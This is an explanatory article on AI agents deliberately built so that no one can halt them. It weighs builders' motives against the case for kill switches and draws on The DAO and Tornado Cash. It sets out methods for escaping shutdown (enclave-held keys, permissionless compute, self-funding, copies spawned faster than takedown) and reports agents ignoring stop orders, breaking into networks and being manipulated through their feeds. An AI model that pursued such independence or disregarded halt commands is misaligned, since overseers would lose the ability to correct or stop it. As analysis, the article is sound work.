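# AI agents built so that no human can stop them: the case for, the case against, and kill conditions set at launch

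## What it means for an agent to have no off-switch

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one. Most of today's agents run a large language model in a loop. The program sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns text proposing a next step, and the program carries out that step, such as sending an email, running code or making a payment. Almost all agents have an off-switch, which here means any power that a person or group keeps to halt them. A few lack one because their makers left it out on purpose.

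An "unstoppable agent" is an AI agent whose design leaves no person or organisation with an off-switch. The makers of these agents, who come mostly from the cryptocurrency world, speak of sovereign or self-sovereign agents, or of DeAgents, short for decentralised AI agents. Defenders argue that if nobody controls an agent, nobody can use it to rob the people who trust it with money, and no company or state can silence it. Many safety researchers and governance scholars object that the same design removes the last remedy when an agent does harm.

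### Who can stop an ordinary agent

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The assistant began mass-deleting messages in her inbox and kept going after she ordered it to stop, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the program (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had told the agent to ask for approval first, but that instruction was lost during context compaction, the step in which an agent shortens its record of a long session so that it still fits into the model.

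An off-switch must be able to stop an agent whatever its model outputs. Ending the program on the Mac mini did this, but Yue's typed orders reached the model as more text, and nothing guaranteed that its next output would follow them.

She had that power both as the agent's operator (the person or organisation that deploys it) and as the owner of the machine. These are often different parties. If an operator rents a server from a cloud company, the company can shut the server down without the operator's consent.

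The company that runs the language model can also stop an agent. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that an agent normally calls the model at every step of its loop, so the company can halt the agent at once by banning the account. Anthropic used a mild form of this power in April 2026, when it stopped letting Claude subscriptions power OpenClaw and similar tools, though users could still pay for the same models in other ways (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). In May it restored the arrangement with a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). The dispute was about cost and capacity, not any agent's conduct. Still, over a weekend, one company changed the terms on which many other people's agents could run.

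Platforms can also restrict an agent by suspending its accounts. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, obtained a $50,000 Bitcoin investment from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and became famous as an AI with its own money. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) counts it as only partly sovereign because X could have suspended its account.

The fifth party is whoever pays for the model calls and the server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of agent independence. At the lowest level, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and money, and the paper describes ending such an agent as trivial.

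X can block an agent from posting without shutting it down, and a model provider's ban does little if the operator can switch to another model within the hour.

### How developers weaken these powers

Whoever administers a computer can normally read and change everything on it. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a hardware-protected area where they can't. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how the chip maker AMD provides this protection. A cloud company runs many customers' systems on one computer using a hypervisor, a supervising program that can normally read all of them. AMD's chips encrypt a protected system's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and they check memory accesses so that tampering triggers an error. The hypervisor still controls when the system runs, but it cannot read what the system computes or change it undetected.

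A program inside an enclave can also generate cryptographic keys and sign messages with them without exposing the keys to the host, as *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes. This is the decisive feature for agents with money, because whoever has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, controls the wallet. If the key is generated inside an enclave and never leaves it, the operator never has it.

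Attestation is meant to give outsiders a reason to believe these claims. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it, a short number that would differ if anyone had altered the software. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to secrets fixed in the hardware during manufacture. A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she expects. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), none of the host, the cloud operator or the enclave's owner can forge the signed fingerprint. The paper adds that outsiders must be able to rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint, since otherwise they learn that some fixed program is running but not which one.

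Asad and colleagues stress that even a perfect report only identifies the software and does not show how it will behave, so a program with a hidden back door gets a valid report like any other. An agent's behaviour is even harder to establish, because someone who has read every line of the surrounding code still cannot tell what the language model will propose next week. The scheme also shifts trust to the chip maker rather than removing the need for it. Researchers have extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of these chips, which made forged reports possible. Someone with special equipment and physical access to a running machine can break the protection of current designs. The claim that the operator cannot read the key therefore means only that she cannot read it by ordinary administrative means.

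Smart contracts weaken the operator's power in another way. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain together. It runs as written and can hold money. Each computer executes the program and checks the result. Hu and Rong explain that, as a result, no single party can change or end a contract unless its author wrote that power into it. Many authors include an upgrade key, a cryptographic key that lets its holder replace the program. Destroying the key makes the program permanent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an autonomous agent on a public blockchain. The agent's developers destroyed its upgrade key on 2 August 2026, after which neither they nor the host could modify the rules that govern the agent's recorded steps.

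However, running a language model inside a smart contract is impractical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Every participating computer has to repeat every calculation, which makes heavy computing far too expensive, and the record is public by default, which rules out secrets. Designers therefore often keep the agent's reasoning and keys in an enclave and its money and fixed rules on a blockchain.

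An agent can avoid depending on a model provider by using an open-weight model, whose developers publish its trained numbers so that anyone can run a copy and no company can revoke it. To avoid depending on the owner of a single machine, the agent can use networks that rent out computing from many independent owners in return for cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) calls this "permissionless compute" because a buyer needs no account and no company's consent. If one owner shuts the agent down, it can continue elsewhere, provided that its keys and memory survive the move. Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to persist as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies must start faster than people shut existing ones down.

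To keep running if the party that pays its bills stops paying, the agent needs its own income. Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C_op, where R is the agent's revenue over some period and C_op is its total cost for model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the blockchain level, but the issuer of the money inside may be able to freeze it. Agents that pay for services mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent that keeps its savings in stablecoins therefore depends on one more party that can cut off its money.

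Platform control is the hardest for an agent to escape. An enclave can hold the password to an agent's account on X, but X still owns the account. When Hu and colleagues interviewed builders of these agents, one developer said that most of the agents collapse once someone cuts off their data feeds or outside services.

### Four powers that come apart

An operator may be able to take an agent's money, alter the agent, read its secrets, or halt it. The phrase "giving up control" doesn't distinguish between these four abilities.

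Three of these are linked. An operator who can alter the program can add a payment to herself, and one who can read the private key can spend the money directly. So a developer who wants to promise users that she cannot take their funds has to give up altering and reading as well as taking. She also has to leave out any function that pays her on request, which users can check only if they can inspect the code. Halting is different because switching off a machine gives nobody the key.

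Computer security distinguishes confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot tamper with the program or its data) and availability (the system keeps running). Allen and colleagues use this scheme to compare the available tools. Enclaves provide confidentiality and integrity, while blockchains provide integrity and availability but no confidentiality on their own. Availability matters most for an agent with no off-switch, and Asad and colleagues write that it "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch." *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for every enclave that protects a whole virtual machine on an untrusted host, because the host decides when the protected system gets processor time and can withhold it indefinitely.

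An agent in an enclave on one rented server can be safe from theft by its operator and still be easy to stop. To give up the power to stop it, a developer has to take a further step, such as enabling the agent to move between hosts or putting its essential rules in a contract with no pause function and no upgrade key. The developer has to justify that step separately.

Conversely, an operator can give up the power to change the rules and still keep nearly full use of the agent's identity. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, nobody can change the rules on the blockchain any more, but the paper concedes that an operator who holds the agent's key can act as the agent. A user who hears only that the rules are permanent might easily, and wrongly, think she is safe from the operator.

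The power to halt an agent can still harm users. If an enclave holds the only copy of a private key and the machine shuts down permanently, no one can move the money that key controls. An operator who can halt an agent can also threaten to do so, and a government can order her to halt it. These are reasons to limit or share the power, and some developers think they justify removing it. But they concern interruption and pressure, which the argument from theft, though the easiest to grasp, does not cover by itself.

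### Stoppable by whom, and unstoppable by whose choice

Developers sometimes describe an agent as unstoppable when they mean only that its operator cannot stop it. Its host, its model provider, or several parties acting together may still be able to. Hu and Rong call a system sovereign when, in practice, no party can unilaterally override its continued existence. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly the underlying infrastructure resists intervention. For example, a large enough majority of the computers that maintain a blockchain can in principle halt a contract on it. Humans can therefore nearly always stop an agent in principle, but often no identifiable person can do it alone, and gathering enough people to do it would be slow and would disrupt everyone else on the same network.

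Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" to include both agents deployed in order to persist and agents that escape their test environment and copy themselves. The main subject here is deliberate release, a decision that its author can defend and others can criticise. Nobody defends an escape as good design, because it is a failure of control. An agent that escapes its limits may also still be stoppable. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, calls an agent rogue when it acts against its operator's wishes. It notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the networks of Hugging Face, an AI company, were rogue by this definition but still ran on OpenAI's own computers, where someone could have unplugged them.

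Finally, autonomy differs from sovereignty. Hu and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to pursue goals without continuous human oversight, though a higher power may still be able to take over. An agent is sovereign when no such power exists. Yue's assistant had no sovereignty, even though it had more autonomy than she wanted. A simple contract that pays out a fixed sum each month, with no upgrade key, has a great deal of sovereignty but hardly any autonomy. Hu and Rong conclude that sovereignty depends on an agent's surroundings rather than its intelligence, so the same program can gain or lose it by moving to a different kind of infrastructure. Better models will make agents more autonomous whether anyone plans it or not, but an agent that stays where its operator put it will be sovereign only if people choose to build it that way.

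People who work on such systems disagree about whether operators should give up the power to stop them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) calls for last-resort mechanisms that can pause an agent or revoke its permissions, on the ground that even rare mistakes are catastrophic when transactions are irreversible. Hu and colleagues note that a kill-switch keeps a human in central control, which the design was meant to remove. An operator can give up the power to take, alter and read while keeping the power to halt, so it is a separate question when, if ever, the power to halt should be given up too.

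## Why developers want agents that nobody controls

Developers tend to group their reasons for building unstoppable agents under the word "trust". Some of these reasons require only that the operator be unable to steal from the agent or secretly change it, while others require that she be unable to halt it as well. Each reason therefore needs to be examined separately to see which powers it gives an operator reason to give up.

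### What builders told interviewers

The best evidence on these motives comes from Hu and colleagues, who interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked what had drawn people to the idea, what difficulties they had met and whether they had thought of building in a kill-switch. They also transcribed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit about agents on Ethereum, a large blockchain that runs smart contracts. The speakers included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The researchers then labelled passages of the transcripts with short codes and grouped similar codes into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

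A study like this can show which reasons builders have, but not how common each reason is. The researchers emailed developers they knew of, then asked interviewees to suggest others (snowball sampling). They acknowledge that this tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. One researcher did most of the coding, and the others reviewed it. Nearly everyone in the sample is a crypto insider. Five of the thirteen interviewees worked for providers of decentralised cloud services or infrastructure, which stand to earn money when people deploy these agents.

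The interviewees did not agree on what a decentralised agent is. Several described a program that runs without human intervention and that nobody can easily edit. A manager at a company in decentralised finance (financial services run by smart contracts) objected that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on a blockchain, and that the agents act on centralised platforms. Hu and colleagues nevertheless compare the two kinds of agent in their ideal form. The main entries of their comparison follow. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that makes decisions by voting through smart contracts.

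| | Ordinary agent | Self-sovereign agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One central party | The agent itself, or a DAO |
| Censorship | Designed to allow it | Resists tampering |
| Single point of failure | High risk | Low risk |
| Accountability | Human owner | Diffuse |
| Faults of the language model | Bias, errors, hallucination, deception | The same |
| Protection against false memories planted by outsiders | No | No |
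| Kill-switch | Yes | Not by default |

"Not by default" means that a developer can still include a kill-switch. The comparison also puts agents that control themselves in the same cell as agents owned by a DAO. But if a DAO's members can vote to halt their agent, it is not unstoppable in the sense used here.

### Theft and hidden changes

AI agents in crypto often issue their own tokens. People buy a token because they expect the agent to become popular, but whoever controls the agent's wallet may hold a large share of the supply. Selling that share all at once, or "dumping" it, makes the price collapse, and the other buyers lose their money. A developer at a blockchain risk-research organisation told Hu and colleagues that people trust an agent because its "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped".

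Even an honest developer can gain customers by making theft impossible, because buyers can't tell in advance which developers are honest, and some won't accept a promise. Phala Network, which rents out enclaves, makes this pitch in *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025). The paper points out that people send money to smart contracts with confidence but take a serious risk when they send it to an AI agent. It calls for "unruggable" agents that deserve the same confidence, so that investors could rely on guaranteed execution instead of human promises.

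A developer at a decentralised cloud provider asked, of an agent that holds people's deposits, "how can you trust it won't be back-doored or hijacked?" He proposed running the agent in an enclave and proving each decision cryptographically. Like any attestation, such a proof would not show that the decision was good.

Both worries are reasons for an operator to give up the powers to take, read and alter, but not the power to halt. The remaining danger is that users' money gets stuck when the agent stops. A developer can reduce that danger by keeping deposits in a smart contract that lets users withdraw their own shares even when the agent is not running, although this is harder for money the agent has already invested elsewhere.

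If only the agent holds the key, no human can dump the tokens, but the agent still can, so the anti-theft argument also depends on the agent choosing not to. One interviewee, a developer at a cloud provider, said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". That is weak support, because Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models, and their interview questions included one about what should happen if an agent starts dumping tokens.

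Money also explains some of the enthusiasm. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners die, says that people put agents on this infrastructure "for a mundane reason: to earn". The owner sets the objective and collects the surplus. According to Hu and colleagues, the agents' tokens had a combined market value of $10 billion by December 2024. Some buyers were not looking for safety. The decentralised-finance manager said that crypto users treated the money they put into one famous agent as a game token and did not really care if they lost it. "Unruggable" is a selling point as well as a security property, though this commercial interest does not make the argument about theft wrong.

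### Proof that no human is pulling the strings

Some developers want to prove that an agent acts alone, a motive that has little to do with money. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, a post by the AI company Nous Research, describes an agent called TEE_HEE, which the company's staff built with members of Teleport, a project of the crypto research company Flashbots. They wanted to prove that a chatbot on X was writing its own posts. Followers of Truth Terminal, the chatbot that had become famous for its Bitcoin investment, could not check this, because its creator also had the password and could have written any of the posts himself. The post compares such an account to a puppet whose independence nobody can prove while the strings are attached, even if the puppeteer promises to leave it alone. A developer cannot solve the problem by promising to forget the password either, since people cannot choose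 to forget things.

The developers therefore had to hand over an account they had once controlled. They gave a program inside an enclave the login details of an email account with no recovery options, and the program replaced the password with one it generated itself. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions that the developers could have used to get back in. Immediately after the password change, the enclave produced an attestation that included the account's username. A reader could compare this with the published code and conclude that the code had exclusive control of the account. From then on, the agent posted every half hour.

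The agent was not fully independent, because its language model ran outside the enclave. The developers state that they trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, to handle the agent's requests faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have tampered with the text before the agent posted it.

The developers kept an off-switch. They wrote that "we can simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran the agent. They also programmed the enclave to reveal the account's credentials to them after seven days, so that a human could recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner. During the first week, the developers could silence TEE_HEE but could not log in and post in its name. An operator with that power still has some influence, because she can stop the agent whenever she dislikes what it is posting. Followers can notice when an account goes quiet, but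 not when a human writes one of its posts. The argument from proof is an argument against secret interference, so it is compatible with letting an operator stop the agent openly.

### Work that outlasts the people behind it

Many groups need someone to carry out their decisions, for example by paying grants that members have approved. People in that role sleep, lose interest or leave. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues that an agent can keep executing a policy while people come and go: "No one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction."

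An ordinary agent with permission to make payments can also work at 3 a.m. while its operator sleeps, and she can still keep an off-switch. The app's creator is describing autonomy rather than sovereignty, and autonomy doesn't require removing any of the four powers. Running as people come and go requires somewhat more, because the agent must not depend on any one person to pay its bills or renew its server. But somebody may still be able to stop an agent that needs nobody's help to continue. If the operator retires and never uses her off-switch, the agent keeps running. The off-switch becomes a problem only if she uses it for bad reasons or if the wrong person gets the key to it.

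The company Ritual, which builds infrastructure for autonomous agents, goes further and treats continued existence as part of what makes something an agent. Its *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* breaks autonomy into seven properties. Privacy means the agent can compute without exposing its internal state, and emancipation means no outside custodian can seize the keys and permissions it needs to act. Financial sovereignty is the ability to hold and spend money, and internet-native interoperability is the ability to use ordinary online services. An agent has computational sovereignty if it runs on a model that no company can revoke. It is teleportable if it can move to another machine with its identity, keys and memory intact, and immortal if its survival depends on a network rather than any single machine.

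Privacy, emancipation and financial sovereignty mostly protect the agent from being read, tampered with or robbed. Computational sovereignty, teleportability and immortality are meant to limit the power to halt it, because they prevent either the model provider or the machine's owner from ending it on their own. Ritual says on its website that an agent can choose among many independent hardware providers, "so no single company can switch it off".

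The longer document gives few reasons why immortality is desirable. It mostly assumes that agents should come to operate with the continuity, privacy and practical agency that humans have. But because enclaves have weaknesses, Ritual also wants a shared register of approved programs and a way to revoke the ones that attackers have compromised, arguing that "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system". A program would need approval to access secrets, so whoever governs the register could presumably cut an agent off from its own keys. That comes close to an off-switch, even if many parties share it.

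The clearest case for an agent that outlives its owner comes from *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design project by Botao Hu, who also led the interview study, and Iris Long. In their design, a person writes a will with the help of an AI interviewer, revises it over several weeks and tests it in a simulation. After she dies, an agent carries out the will with money she left it. So far people have drafted and simulated such wills, but nobody has activated one.

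Anyone may report the person's death to the blockchain by filing a claim backed by a deposit. Official registries, human witnesses or a long silence strengthen the claim, and the time allowed for challenging it gets shorter as the evidence gets stronger. Any authenticated sign of life from the person cancels the process. Once the claim is accepted, nobody can change the will. The money goes into an investment fund, and the agent may spend only what the fund earns, so that the agent can keep running indefinitely.

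One early participant asked the agent to maintain and retouch their social media photos forever. Another, from a background of Chinese ancestor veneration, wanted it to bless the grandchildren each year at the Qingming festival, when families honour their dead. The grandchildren's offerings of cryptocurrency would pay for the agent's computing. Christian participants tended to insist that the agent speak about them, never as them. The design itself conflicts with the Buddhist teaching of letting go, since the agent cannot stop.

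Here the power to halt the agent really does threaten what the person wants. If her heirs can switch it off after she dies, her instructions last only as long as they find them convenient. So she has a reason to keep that power from her relatives, from companies and perhaps from courts. Even so, the protocol lets her will name a group of descendants, a court or a community vote as the means of ending the agent, and no one may end it in any other way.

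Hu and Long also give a strong argument against their own design. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and readers have *The Trial* because Brod refused. Older kinds of will all depend on living people, who can adapt the instructions of the dead when circumstances change. "Trust was the safety valve," they write, and a will that nobody can revise lacks that protection if it begins to harm the living. For the same reason, the law has long limited how far the dead may control property.

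### Censorship and concentrated power

Many people in crypto object in principle to systems that depend on one trusted party. Allen and colleagues trace this attitude to the cypherpunks, a movement that used cryptography to protect people from surveillance and control. The same tradition also produced end-to-end encrypted messaging and the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Allen and colleagues add that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

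Two of the developers whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said an agent on a blockchain appeals to them because no single entity can edit or manipulate it. The researchers describe this as a wish to "trust in machines over humans" in roles that invite error, corruption or monopoly. An agent that moderates a community or distributes its funds would apply the agreed rules to everyone, and no administrator could make exceptions for friends.

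Some builders connect this with the idea of intelligence as a commons, a shared resource that belongs to its users. A decentralised-AI researcher contrasted opaque commercial services with agents that manage their own treasuries and that people can own and audit. The creator of the social app stressed that votes and payments are visible on the blockchain, so anyone can check whether the agent did what a proposal said. A speaker in one of the recordings described AI "politicians" for allocating funds, with configurations that anyone can read and predictions that anyone can rerun.

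These are good reasons to take power away from a single administrator, but not to take it away from everybody, because people who hold a resource in common normally want to change its rules when the rules turn out badly. A community could let its members halt or alter the agent by vote but not alone, and much of what builders say against concentrated power supports that arrangement.

When the goal is to resist censorship, the threat may be the shutdown itself. Suppose an agent publishes documents that a government wants to suppress. The government can order the operator to switch the agent off, without stealing its money or rewriting its program, and she may have to obey if she can. If she can't, the order achieves nothing and officials have less reason to threaten her. An enclave alone gives little protection in this case, because its host can shut it down. The host can also block the messages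 going into and out of the enclave, as *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) points out, and so silence an agent that is still running.

Censorship resistance gives developers the strongest reason to remove the power to halt an agent, but the interview study offers less support for this motive than one might expect. Hu and colleagues list it among the forces behind these agents, though the builders they quote on their motives talk mostly about money and tampering. Protection from censorship also covers material that nobody would call dissent. On the app whose creator the researchers interviewed, agents had published content that broke the community's norms, and no one could delete it.

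### The off-switch as a weapon

Critics often reply that a developer could give up the powers to steal and alter and keep only the power to halt the agent. Builders answer that whoever holds the off-switch, or steals its key, can use it for extortion or censorship.

The blockchain industry made a version of this argument while the European Union was drafting rules that would have required a stop function in some smart contracts. In *Open Letter About Concerns and Proposed Refinements* (2023), a group of companies and associations warned that the rules could force public blockchains to introduce "single points of failure" and undo the guarantee that nobody can change a contract. The Daily Hodl (2024), a crypto news site, argued that smart contracts exist to avoid "termination dictated by authorities" and that a kill switch would give attackers another way in.

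The danger is real, but it depends heavily on how the developer designs the switch. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) examines the same problem in Ethereum tokens whose administrators can pause all transactions. The paper accepts that an administrator, or a thief with her key, could abuse an indefinite pause, but notes that a pause may be necessary to stop attackers from exploiting a newly discovered flaw in the program. It proposes a pause that ends automatically at a deadline, after which nobody can pause the contract again for some time. An extortionist could then threaten only a temporary interruption.

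An off-switch that only pauses an agent until a deadline would not be enough if the agent had become dangerous, since it would then start up again. Other designs require several key-holders to agree before they can halt an agent. Both designs weaken the builders' objection to off-switches. The objection is sound against an unlimited switch held by one person, but it leaves open whether a limited or shared one would do more good than harm. A thief who steals a key that can only halt an agent also gets much less than one who steals a key to its wallet.

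### The builders' own doubts

Many of the people who build these agents also worry about them. The developer who said that agents would not dump their tokens also told Hu and colleagues that agents can set harmful goals for themselves, and that it would then be hard to call them neutral technology. The same developer compared the risk of an agent beyond human intervention to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The comparison is apt because these agents have lasting control over something valuable, and an attacker may be able to influence an agent without obtaining its keys.

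Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce successors. A developer told the researchers that adversaries had flooded the social media feed of one of these agents with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. An enclave offers no defence against this, because the program runs exactly as written but receives false information. In an ordinary deployment, an operator who noticed the deception could stop the agent and clear its memory. Allen and colleagues note that in a decentralised setting no one can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment.

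Hu and colleagues call the result a paradox. Builders remove human operators because they consider people untrustworthy, then rely on a language model that is prone to errors, hallucination and manipulation. The infrastructure prevents anyone from interfering with the agent, even when it is wrong. The comparison between agents and smart contracts fails here, because users can read a simple contract and work out what it will do.

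A cloud developer said that it is very hard to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless it is built in from the start, and just as hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not restart elsewhere. Yet the researchers found that builders had not fully foreseen many of the problems they met. If developers learn what can go wrong only after launch, they have a practical reason to keep some way of intervening, at least in their early agents.

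Concern about liability may push some developers the other way. The developer who made the nuclear comparison said their team had not launched a certain coin but did control whether the associated agent stayed running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". On that view, an off-switch brings liability, so a cautious developer has a self-interested reason to give it up, whether or not a court would accept the excuse.

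Several interviewees had already settled for less than full independence. One wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or high-risk actions, and another suggested a group of key-holders who could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. The developer from the cloud provider, who called self-sovereignty the next level after autonomy, lets customers choose whether a single key, several keys or a DAO vote governs updates and execution. He had also added a rule to Spore.fun that shuts down an agent whose market value falls for two weeks. In his talk at the summit, Buterin described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

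## Earlier software that nobody could stop: The DAO and Tornado Cash

Developers were releasing software without an off-switch long before they could build it on language models. People on both sides of the argument over unstoppable agents cite two smart contract systems on Ethereum. The DAO was an investment fund that an attacker drained in 2016. Tornado Cash is a privacy service that the US government tried to cut off with sanctions in 2022.

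### How an attacker drained The DAO

The DAO, named after the general term "decentralised autonomous organisation", was a venture capital fund with no managers or employees. Its founders, who ran the German start-up Slock.it, put the fund's rules into a smart contract. After it opened in April 2016, more than 18,000 people sent it about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. In return they got tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance.

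An investor who disliked the majority's choices could leave by "splitting". The contract moved her share of the ether into a new fund with the same code, called a child DAO, then paid her any reward she was owed, and only then set her balance to zero. This order was the flaw, because sending ether to a contract on Ethereum makes that contract's code run. The attacker collected the reward through a contract that immediately requested another split. Because the balance had not yet been set to zero, The DAO moved the same share again. Someone with a share of 100 ether who repeated this twenty times would move 2,000 ether. Programmers call this technique reentrancy because the attacker enters a function again before its first run has finished.

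On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund and worth more than $50 million. Anyone could watch it happen on the public ledger, but the contract had no pause function and nobody held an upgrade key. Token holders could have voted to move the money to a repaired contract, but a vote took two weeks. The volunteers who vetted the recipients of investments could not block a split. The computers that run Ethereum did not block the transfers either, because they were all executing the contract correctly.

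Nobody could fix the flaw, so the best defence was to use it to move the remaining ether before another thief could take it. A few days later, a group of friendly hackers moved most of it into their own child DAOs, intending to give it back.

Luckily for investors, a child DAO could not pay anything out during its first 27 days, so the attacker could not yet spend the ether they had taken.

### Changing the ledger instead of the contract

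The Ethereum community used that time to argue about whether to intervene from outside the contract. Developers first proposed that miners, who then added new blocks of transactions to the ledger, should refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. Shortly before the change was due to take effect, researchers noticed that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to check and that miners would have to discard without pay. The developers dropped the plan.

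The other option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that older versions of the software reject. Developers wrote a new version that listed the accounts of The DAO and its child DAOs. On 20 July 2016, at block number 1,920,000, every computer running this version moved the ether in those accounts to a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. This was a single exception to the rule that ether moves only when a key-holder or a contract's code sends it. The new version did not rewrite The DAO's program or undo anyone else's transactions.

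Supporters of the fork argued that everybody knew what the contract was meant to do and that the attacker had stolen from it. The DAO held around 14% of all ether, and Ethereum planned to move to a system that gave people with more ether more say over which blocks the network accepted. Leaving a thief with a large stake therefore looked dangerous for everyone. Supporters also said that a blockchain's rules are whatever its users agree to run, so a change that users freely adopt does not break them.

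Opponents replied that Ethereum's selling point was that contracts run as written. The DAO's own terms stated that its code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language, and investors had accepted those terms. Opponents also warned that if the community rescued one badly written contract, the next group of losers would ask for the same, and governments would learn that they could demand changes too. Some prominent Ethereum developers had also bought The DAO's tokens, so they stood to gain from refunds. A poll weighted by holdings was roughly 87% in favour, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

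People who refused to install the new version kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. It still runs in 2026, and the attacker's withdrawals remain valid there. The community could therefore stop the theft only on the ledger that most people use.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites the episode as evidence that halting a single rogue contract took "a contested hard fork of the entire network". That is fair, though the fork took the contract's money away rather than strictly halting it. No investor, founder or judge acting alone could halt The DAO, but a large majority acting together could make it harmless.

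Later events suggest that such a majority rarely forms. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, making more than 500,000 ether inaccessible. The loss was around $150 million, the victims were identifiable, and nobody had stolen the ether. In a poll of ether holders in April 2018, a small majority of the vote opposed restoring the code, and the money is still stuck. The fear that one rescue would lead to many others has so far proved wrong. Because a majority may not form, a community that releases an unstoppable agent cannot rely on a fork to stop it. Designers of many later crypto systems have preferred to build in an emergency shutdown.

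### How Tornado Cash hid payments, and how its developers gave up control

Unlike The DAO's makers, who left out an off-switch and regretted it, the makers of Tornado Cash had one and deliberately removed it. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes the system in detail. Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who connects a wallet to a person can look up all of that wallet's transactions. Tornado Cash hides the link between the wallet that sends money and the one that receives it. Users pay a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool, which is a smart contract, and each receives a secret code. Later a user can withdraw the same amount to a different wallet by giving the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one.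 The contract also records a marker derived from the secret, so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

The pool's privacy depends on how many people use it. Observers can easily match a lone user's withdrawal to her deposit, but this becomes very difficult with thousands of users.

Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019, and at first they could still change the pools. In 2020 they announced a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people each added a random secret to the numbers on which the proofs rely. As long as at least one participant destroyed their secret, nobody could use the secrets to forge a withdrawal. The developers installed the result and permanently gave up their administrative power over the pools, leaving at least twenty contracts that nobody could change.

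A DAO whose members hold a token called TORN can still change optional features by vote. One of these is a register of relayers, third parties who pay a user's transaction fee so that the payment does not reveal who she is. Most relayed withdrawals generate a further fee for TORN holders who have locked up their tokens to vote. Neither the TORN holders nor the relayers can control the pools.

### Sanctions on a program

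Ordinary people had good reasons to use the pools. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs in the case, donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Thieves used it as well. According to Willett, nearly a quarter of the money that went into mixers such as Tornado Cash in 2022 had links to money laundering, and North Korean hackers sent more than 65% of their stolen cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021. North Korea spends the proceeds on nuclear weapons and missiles.

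In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), blacklisted Tornado Cash. The listing covered the project's website and 37 smart contracts, including the permanent ones, and Americans could no longer legally deal with them. GitHub, which hosted the source code, took it down, and the stablecoin issuer Circle froze its tokens at the listed addresses. The pools kept accepting deposits and paying out withdrawals.

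This pattern fits a general point in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025). Governments cannot stop a contract on a blockchain, but they can pressure the exchanges, custodians and stablecoin issuers that people use to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods. Marino and Juels add that determined users can avoid this pressure, for example by choosing exchanges in countries with weak rules. Even partial pressure damages a mixer, however, because sanctions scare off law-abiding users first, and every user who leaves makes the remaining ones easier to trace.

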